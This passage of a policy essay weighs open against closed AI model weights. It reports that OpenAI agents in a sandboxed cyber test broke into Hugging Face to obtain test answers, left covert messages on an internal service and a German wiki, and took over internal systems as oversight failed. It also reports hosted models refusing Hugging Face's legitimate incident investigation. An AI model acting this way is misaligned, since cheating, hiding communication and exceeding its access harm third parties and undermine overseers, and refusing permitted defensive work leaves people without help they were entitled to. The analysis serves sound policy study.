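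Tse and colleagues' decision to leave loss of control out of the framework is therefore reasonable as a description of the evidence, but less reasonable as a plan for managing the risk. They accept that nobody can withdraw published weights. If the first substantial evidence is an open-weight model that escapes and keeps itself running, adding loss of control to the framework at that point will affect only later releases.

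## What risks does tight central control carry?

A company that runs every copy of a model can shut them all down, but everyone who relies on the model also relies on that company. If the world depended on a few closed models, one failure could cut off everyone at once, and one theft could put a model beyond its developer's control. A few companies, and the governments with power over them, would decide who gets access. Outsiders would have to trust much of what the companies said without being able to check it. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how a closed developer can lose control of its own system.

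### An attack that began as a test

The breach began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never meant to release. They reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. About 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

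OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. They began leaving one another messages on an internal service in May, and OpenAI's technical report says one of its teams noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the messages again, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the service, and took it offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect them with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face helped OpenAI make the connection.

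Central control didn't produce a quick response, because somebody still had to notice the problem and decide that it was serious. Once OpenAI had decided, it could shut down work on that family of models and lock away the weights, which no publisher of open weights can do. It had done nearly all of this by 23 July, though it found one more version running on 29 July.

The case is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. When the company repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI ran this check itself, after the fact. If the result is right, the danger was greatest inside the company, where staff work with the most capable models and sometimes need safeguards turned off.

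### When a refusal blocks the defender

Hugging Face had to reconstruct a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The investigators had to show the models real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked them as if they were attackers. The investigators then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on the company's own systems.

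Better tuning wouldn't fully solve this, because the text of a request often doesn't reveal who sent it. Suppose 1,000 people send attack code to a hosted model, 950 of them defenders and 50 of them attackers, and the two groups send much the same code. A filter that sees only the code can turn away nearly all of both groups or help nearly all of both. To separate them, the company needs to know something about the sender. (These numbers are invented.)

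Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. It is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they won't be locked out of in an emergency, but much weaker evidence about net risk. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun containing it, so GLM-5.2 mainly sped up the investigation. Attackers can download the same model, and we can't tell from one successful investigation how many break-ins the model has helped with.

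An attack by closed models also doesn't show that open-weight models are safer. A criminal could permanently remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and give it the same task. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which gave it a reason to make a stronger claim, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Outages, theft and power over access

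Suppose a hospital relies on an AI service that is down 1% of the time. If it could switch among five such services that failed independently, all five would be down at once only one ten-billionth of the time. But if all five ran on the same cloud company's machines, and that company failed 0.1% of the time, the hospital would be without AI at least 0.1% of the time, however many more services it added on that cloud.

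Users can also lose access for non-technical reasons. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic cut off every customer for nearly three weeks. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it, but would have had to maintain the machines and correct the model's flaws itself.

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would escape its deployment safeguards, and a developer that relies on those safeguards has less reason to remove hazardous material from the training data. The stolen model might therefore be more dangerous than one prepared for release. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research systems and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. That is not the same as copying a leading model's weights, and the agents were looking for test answers rather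 than what a spy would seek.

Keeping leading models in fewer companies lowers the risk of theft, because there are fewer places to guard, but it raises the risk from outages. If each company had an independent 2% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one company and nearly 10% with five.

The companies also decide who counts as a defender. According to The Record, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters only after the incident. A small hospital attacked by a criminal gang might wait much longer, or never learn it could apply.

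Governments may abuse central control more seriously than companies do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a company post on 27 July that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Outsiders could not download such a model, and filters against misuse would not help, because its operators would be the ones misusing it.

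### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and inferred that the company knew about it. OpenAI didn't give a date in its statement, and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

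No US law required it to tell anyone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

To investigate the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained that it had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The reviewers give a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they had only six days on the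 premises, and the period they covered ended before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, says such groups have to consider how hard to push because they depend on the companies they investigate for future access.

Nobody needs such permission to test an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues write that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves, attack it with the tools a real adversary would have, and study its internal workings, which some safety research requires. Because Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, its rival Anthropic could show how easily the model's safeguards fail. Z.ai can't examine Claude the same way. Much of what researchers know about the durability of built-in safeguards also comes from models they could download and retrain.

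Outsiders cannot learn how a company behaves from a model's weights, though. If OpenAI had published its research model, outsiders could have measured the model's hacking skill, but they would still have needed the company's logs to learn what its agents did in July. Tse and colleagues also accept that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training from the weights alone. A law requiring companies to report incidents and admit auditors would provide information that open release does not.

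### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, a group of technology firms published a letter defending open weights, while some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories. PPC Land reported 77 by 27 July, and the August version on Microsoft's website has about 270. Amodei's post was partly a reply to the letter.

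Both sides have money at stake. The State of AI describes the first signatories as mostly chip makers, cloud companies, software firms, open-source organisations and investors. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent out the machines, and software firms save money by not paying for closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days. Restrictions on open rivals would probably help both companies, so self-interest explains their signatures less well, although signing a letter requires little of them.

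Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells closed models, was heading for a stock-market listing, and was the only leading American AI company that declined to sign. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused it of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Amodei denies wanting protection from competition. But two measures he proposes, tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, would also slow companies that compete with his.

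| Issue | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and competition | More organisations can build on advanced AI, and rivalry lowers prices | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customers' control | Users keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Concentration | A few closed models are single points of failure that can break unseen | Gives no direct answer |
| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Wide access may help attackers at least as much |
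| Safeguards | Many researchers can find flaws and improve protections | Doubts that open weights necessarily make this easier |
| Loss of control over copies | A real risk, but no reason for a ban | A reason to test every sufficiently capable model before release |
| Distillation | Mostly legitimate; the law should target unlawful copying | Wants targeted action against industrial-scale operations |
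| A ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed |

The two sides' arguments about defence partly concern different dangers. The signatories write about cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face investigation is an example in their favour. Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Both could be right, in which case the balance between attack and defence would be different for a model with strong hacking skills and little biological knowledge than for a model with both.

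The evidence on safeguards is also split. Open weights make it easier to learn which safeguards fail, which supports the signatories' position. Outside researchers, for example, have found weaknesses in tamper-resistant training that its inventors missed. But open weights also support Amodei's position, because they make weaknesses harder to fix in every copy. A better safeguard protects only the copies whose owners install it.

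Amodei's case is incomplete because it doesn't address concentration. He wants developers to test models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing them, but the July breach showed that testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped during a cyber risk test, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the incident, so testing needs its own containment rules. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to work.

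The signatories want to avoid restrictions that would stifle competition or drive development overseas. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using these models would not affect the attackers he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The remaining dispute is about what a developer should have to prove before release, and who pays for it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics fear *regulatory capture*, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, which would reduce the burden on small developers but not on one trying to catch up with the leaders. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large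 AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

### Do more copies mean more diversity?

In their argument about single points of failure, the signatories assume that open release gives society a variety of systems. It certainly gives society more copies of each system, and if 1,000 organisations run their own, no single outage, bankruptcy or government order stops them all. But all the copies share any flaw in the weights.

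A rough way to measure this is to count base models according to how much people use them:

effective number of models = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + ...)

Here each *s* is the share of products built on one base model. Suppose an open market has 1,000 products built on three base models, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The squared shares sum to 0.38, so the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. A closed market with four separately trained models and equal shares would score 4. By this measure, the closed market is more diverse than the open one, despite the open market's 1,000 products.

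The formula treats different base models as fully independent, which overstates their independence. If two companies trained their models on answers from the same teacher model, both might have picked up its mistakes. The formula also counts only flaws in the models and ignores differences between the organisations that run them. Hugging Face benefited from both kinds of variety in July, because GLM-5.2 came from a different developer and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines. A second copy of a model trained to refuse the same requests wouldn't have helped much.

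Wide distribution protects well against outages and withdrawal of access. It protects against shared flaws only if several developers train capable models separately and publish them, and few do so now.

### Vetted access and other middle arrangements

Under *vetted access*, a company checks who its customers are and relaxes its filters for those it trusts. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Hugging Face joined after the breach, works this way. In the earlier example of 1,000 people sending attack code to a hosted model, the company might approve 600 of the 950 defenders in advance and mistakenly approve two of the 50 attackers. The other 350 defenders would still get refusals, as Hugging Face did. Approval is of little use unless it comes before an emergency, and criminals can steal an approved customer's account.

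A company could let vetted organisations run the model on their own machines. They could then keep working during an outage and keep their data private, but there would be many more places to steal the weights from. If 50 organisations each had an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 64%.

| Arrangement | Risks of central control that remain | Risks of wide distribution that remain |
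|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Outages, theft, company control over who gets in, little outside scrutiny | Impostors and stolen accounts, though the company can cut them off |
| Vetted organisations hold the weights | Company control over who gets in, little scrutiny by anyone else | Theft from any holder, uneven updates, no sure way to recall copies |
| Hosted models with compulsory audits and incident reports | Outages, theft, company control over access | Few, unless the weights leak |
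| Hosted models, with an open-weight model in reserve | Dependence on a few companies for the newest abilities | Attackers can use the reserve model too |

Auditing and vetting solve different problems, so a government could require both. Unlike METR and Redwood, auditors with a legal right of entry wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill, but they wouldn't help a defender whose request the model had refused.

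Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before an incident. This requires suitable hardware and a developer willing to publish such a model. The model doesn't have to be the best available, since GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack despite trailing the leading closed models.

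## Can defenders prepare before the capability spreads?

Having a capable model ready helps a company like Hugging Face investigate a break-in, but before attackers get better tools, a hospital or water company also has to find and fix the weak points in its systems and plan for attacks that succeed anyway. Whether it has enough time depends on how early it learns of a new capability and how long that capability takes to spread.

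### Slowing the spread instead of stopping it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments can't contain a dangerous AI capability forever, but that society usually gets some warning before it becomes widespread. She calls this warning period an *adaptation buffer*, which is much the same as the preparation window.

Her argument depends on what a government is trying to restrict. The government can keep track of the few companies that train the most advanced models. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of capability, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year, so the government would have to watch more and more people.

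Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons still need enriched uranium, which gives inspectors a physical bottleneck to control. Even so, control has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

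Toner supports short delays. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to doing so. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, so the warning may have come early enough to be useful.

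She doesn't promise that the strategy will work. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new threats could also arrive at once. She limits the argument to misuse because society has long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than people.

### Avoiding, withstanding and repairing harm

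*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI without changing what AI can do or who has it. The paper divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and one of its examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.

Avoidance makes the group less likely to attempt the attack, for instance if countries have agreed to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps because the operator has already used AI to find and repair flaws. Remedy limits the damage if the attack succeeds. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients during a blackout, and a city that has rehearsed restarting its grid can end the blackout sooner.

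In the earlier formula for expected harm, avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, and remedy lowers the harm per success. Because the formula multiplies these three factors, modest reductions in each can together produce a large reduction in expected harm. If each factor fell by 30%, expected harm would fall by about two thirds.

Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to prompt ideas and don't estimate how well each one works. They also warn that knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a response. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known, but defenders against a new AI capability may have only months.

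### What a shorter lag costs

Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in many computer systems, and defenders learn of this on the day the developer announces the model. Every three months they repair half of the systems that are still vulnerable. After *t* months:

share still exposed = (1/2)^(*t*/3)

The table gives the share still exposed when an equally capable open-weight model appears. All the repair rates are invented.

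| Capability lag | Half of the rest repaired every three months | Same rate, but repairs start two months late | Half of the rest repaired every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10% | 16% | 82% |
| 7 months | 20% | 31% | 87% |
| 4 months | 40% | 63% | 93% |

If the lag shrinks from ten months to four, attackers with the open-weight model find four times as many exposed systems. To bring the exposed share back down to 10%, defenders would have to repair half of the remaining systems about every five weeks. Starting repairs two months late leaves as many systems exposed as shortening the lag by two months, so in this example, warning defenders two months earlier helps as much as delaying the release by two months.

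For the slow systems in the last column, the lag makes little difference, because at that rate defenders would need about ten years to get exposure down to 10%.

Real repairs rarely proceed at a steady rate, as the patching of Heartbleed showed. The example also starts with a fixed set of flaws, but defenders with a powerful new model keep finding more.

### How much did Project Glasswing fix in time?

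Anthropic gave some defenders Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. Their head start, as Fasano and colleagues call it, ended when GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August.

The defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

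Anthropic gave two reasons to expect a low number at that stage. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some patch flaws without announcing it. But later counts were not much better.

| Published in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported | 530 | 75 |
| June | Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 |
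| September | Everything Anthropic's own scanning had flagged | 26,153 | 202 or 421 |
| October | Partners' and Anthropic's verified flaws | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches |
| November | Everything Anthropic's own scanning had flagged | 37,966 | 217 |

The June count comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The September count is the closest to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes (0.8% of everything flagged) in Anthropic's public record of individual flaws but 421 (1.6%) on its dashboard, and could not reconcile the two.

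Those percentages make the project look worse than it was, because nobody had yet checked most of the 26,153. Anthropic had reported about 2,300 to maintainers, excluding those it withdrew or marked as duplicates. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of these by the lower count, or perhaps twice that by the higher one. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed when attackers could download a comparable model.

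The partners found more, with at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, which also reports that more than 33,000 of the flaws from the whole effort were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports 9,300 patches and says that the partner data come from only 33 organisations. One patch can fix several flaws, so dividing 9,300 by 135,000 would not give the share fixed. The patch count also dates from October, and there appears to be no public figure for patches released before late August.

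Nobody seems to have counted how many fixes users had installed. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in one version of the browser probably disappeared from users' computers quickly. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. The developers have patched it, but each device stays vulnerable until somebody updates it.

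### Why fixing took longer than finding

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, a person usually has to reproduce it, reassess how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

Many reports also turn out to be less serious than they look. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but curl's lead developer confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Garrity found that, among the flaws in Anthropic's record that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but maintainers must spend time working out which reports matter.

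The backlog was still growing in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability information, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic has an interest in the opposite conclusion. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic's own totals are also inconsistent, which can't be explained by the sensible practice of keeping unpatched flaws secret.

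VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers were known to have exploited only two. The low number could mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, but it could also mean that attackers preferred easier targets or that nobody noticed the attacks, so it doesn't show that the head start was long enough.

### Would wider access have helped?

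In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects that restricting Mythos Preview kept it from defenders while attackers gained open-weight models that were nearly as good. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window for defenders who can use the most capable closed systems, but most defenders couldn't use Mythos Preview.

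Whether wider access would have helped depends on who got it. More outsiders scanning open-source code would have sent more reports to maintainers who already had too many. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Giving more such companies Mythos Preview in April would probably have produced more repairs before August, though it would also have created more opportunities for theft and misuse.

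In October, Anthropic opened its restricted models to more defenders, including infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers who pass its checks. By then GLM-5.3 had been available to everyone for over a month.

### When more searching favours the defender

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a simple model to show that the answer can change as both sides improve. Suppose a system has *V* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Then:

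expected unfixed flaws that attackers find = *A* × (1 − *D*/*V*)

In this example, a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders find the same number of them. The last column, which is not part of the original model, shows what happens if defenders fix only a tenth of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 10% of what they find |
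|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides helps attackers. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, attackers have few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive, and find it in ground invasions too. An army that can guard only half a border leaves gaps for an invader, while one twice as large may leave none.

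In the last column, further searching never helps defenders. With the added assumption, this happens whenever they fix less than half of the flaws they find. By September, maintainers had fixed far less than half of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. A company that promptly repairs its own code may fix well over half, so the same open-weight model could make that company safer and a volunteer project less safe.

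The original model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody introduces new flaws. New software constantly brings new flaws, which helps attackers. But if both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders as long as they repair them first. Anthropic says it is seeing more of this overlap. It will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, starting in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Maintainers will have less time to make repairs, but keeping a flaw secret for longer is of little use if attackers can find it themselves.

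Fixing most flaws may not be enough. If a network has 100 entrances and each has an independent 1% chance of being open, an attacker who can use any of them has a 63% chance of getting in. An attacker who instead has to get past three independent barriers, each with a 10% chance of failing, has a 0.1% chance. Extra login checks, limits on what each account can reach and good logs can provide such barriers, and they work even against flaws nobody has found.

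Wide access to a capable model helps defenders most when they can fix the flaws they find, get the fixes to every user, and stop an attacker who finds a remaining gap. A company that runs a well-monitored online service can do all of this. A maker of cheap home routers might fix a flaw in a day and still leave most of its customers exposed for years.

### Old equipment and biology

Some systems will take longer to repair than the capability is likely to take to spread. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic expects fixes for critical infrastructure and other hard-to-deploy software to take longer than its new deadline, and will agree a separate schedule with the supplier. The same goes for flaws in the rules that computers use to communicate over the internet, because many suppliers may have to change their products together. An operator of old industrial equipment may have to stop a plant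 to install an update, or replace the equipment if its maker no longer supports it.

Suppose 900 ordinary systems and 100 old industrial ones are vulnerable, and defenders repair the ordinary ones at the quick rate from the earlier example and the old ones at the slow rate. After four months, 357 ordinary systems and 93 old ones are still vulnerable. After two years, about 4 ordinary systems and 63 old ones are. Almost all the remaining danger is then in the systems hardest to fix, and some of them may run water or power supplies. Their operators can still use the first few months to disconnect machines from the internet, install backups and practise working by hand.

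Preparing for biological threats is harder still, because a software update can't protect people from a virus. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in the field.

These measures would take very different amounts of time. A government can buy masks that already exist, though factories need time to fill a large order. It can write a screening rule fairly quickly, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, as a criminal needs only one permissive AI model. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Researchers have been trying to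 develop a universal flu vaccine for decades.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their idea of covering every gap helps explain why broad defences are appealing. An attacker can choose among pathogens, so a vaccine against one leaves the others available. Masks and early detection work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has predicted.

Delaying a model's release by a few months does little to help with defensive measures that take years. If a country needed 18 months to build up its stock of masks and the capability lag were six months, it would have to start a year before the first closed model had the dangerous ability. It would be spending money based on a forecast that might be wrong, although the masks would also be useful in a natural epidemic.

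## How should a release that cannot be undone be judged?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't get them back. It has to decide whether to publish before anyone knows what people will do with the model, or with modified versions that nobody has made yet. Much of the debate about these decisions concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible.

### Estimating what one release adds

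In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) split the estimate into six steps, based on how security engineers analyse threats. One of their worked examples is altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent.

The reviewer first describes the threat, including the kind of misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they have. They then set out the risk that exists without open-weight models. For example, people were already making fake sexual images of real people with photo-editing software, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. Finally, the reviewer describes the existing defences, such as a non-profit that gets known images taken down across several platforms.

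At the fourth step, the reviewer looks for evidence of added risk, and in this case there was plenty. People could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the tuned version with others who had no technical skill, and there were already victims. At the fifth step, the reviewer judges how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread wasn't realistic, although platforms could remove versions tailored to the purpose. Finally, the reviewer writes down the assumptions and doubts behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

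Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model. But they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that improving models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Neither assumption has looked safe since August 2026, when attackers could download GLM-5.3 while most defenders still had no access to Mythos Preview. Their low estimate of the risk is out of date, but because they wrote down their assumptions, a reviewer can see which parts to redo.

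Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six could show by itself that open-weight models had increased the risk. The gaps don't make the studies wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and a reviewer shouldn't take them as evidence that the increase was small.

The estimate also depends on what the reviewer compares the release with. Releasing a model may add little risk compared with a world where people can already download one almost as good, but a lot compared with offering the same model only through an API. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle the decision, because the six steps include no way to weigh added risk against benefits. They also leave out what would be lost by not releasing a model and any dangers nobody has thought of.

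### Ten small additions

Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each release raises the existing risk by 5%. A reviewer who allows increases of up to 5% would approve them all. The risk would then be about 1.63 times its original level (1.05¹⁰), and defences would have to cut it by about 39% to bring it back to that level.

This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A regulator could instead compare every release with the level of risk on a fixed date and allow a total increase of, say, 20%. The fourth release would then break the limit, although it is no riskier than any of the first three. Developers who expected this would have a reason to publish before the allowance ran out.

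DeepSeek's release policy, from 3 December 2026, compares each model with the best existing ones, so its thresholds move as those improve. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three tiers. L1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish their weights. L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the world's leading models. Before releasing one, DeepSeek must check it against its *red lines* (outcomes it considers unacceptable), take strict precautions, give specific approval and consider a release in stages. L3 models match or beat the world's leading models. DeepSeek won't publish their weights unless it can show that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines.

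A model that DeepSeek would have put in L2 can drop to L1 when a rival publishes a stronger one, even though the first model is no safer. Its marginal risk has fallen because attackers can use the rival's model instead. But if every company followed the same policy, each new model would raise the level of danger allowed for easy release, and nobody would have to add up the increases.

The usual reply to the rising-baseline objection is that refusing one release changes little if everyone else goes ahead. In the example, if one developer refuses and nine publish, the increase is 55% instead of 63%. If somebody else soon publishes a model with the same abilities, refusing only delays the increase. This argument is good for a company whose model is well behind the best available one but poor for the leader, because nobody else can yet supply what the leader is holding back. All ten developers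 could also make this argument, and if they all published, they would together cause the full 63% increase.

Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's use of marginal risk makes its risk assessment depend on what other developers do. They warn that a company with weak or vague thresholds puts pressure on stricter companies to match it, and they propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. A shared minimum would weaken the excuse that others will publish anyway, provided it covered the few companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

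Hedlin (2026) argues instead, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that because others will proceed, the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will cede the field to China. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A safer American model would help businesses that want good safeguards but now have to settle for weak ones. It would do much less to stop attackers, who could keep using the most permissive model that was good enough. If the American model were also the most capable, it would itself raise the baseline of openly available capability.

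### What waiting is worth

When a decision can't be reversed and better information is coming, waiting can be better than acting now, even if acting now looks worthwhile. Economists call the benefit of waiting *option value*. The example below uses invented numbers to show where it comes from.

A developer thinks its new model has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring society 100 units of benefit if the model is harmless and 300 units of harm if it is dangerous. Waiting three months for more tests would reduce the benefit of publishing a harmless model from 100 units to 90.

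| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, and tests catch every dangerous model | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, and tests catch half of dangerous models | 90 | −150 | 42 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 90 | −300 | 12 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible after three months | 100 | −15 | 77 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, which is worth 0, but waiting for a good test is much better than either. Waiting is better because the release cannot be undone, as the last row shows. If the developer could recall every copy as soon as it discovered the danger, it would do best to publish at once and learn from experience. A company that only hosts its model is roughly in this position.

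In this example, the test justifies the wait if it catches more than about 13% of dangerous models and never rejects a harmless one. The standard is much higher when the possible harm is greater. If a dangerous model would do 3,000 units of harm to society instead of 300, publishing after the test would be worthwhile only if the test caught more than 88% of dangerous models. A cheap, imperfect test could therefore be enough for a model that might increase fraud but far from enough for one that might help cause an epidemic.

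The ten units lost by waiting represent losses to real people. Tse and colleagues list some of those who benefit from open weights, including speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, users without a reliable internet connection and organisations that can't let sensitive data leave their premises. Waiting can also hurt security teams. If Z.ai had still been holding back GLM-5.2 in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had to find another model to investigate its break-in.

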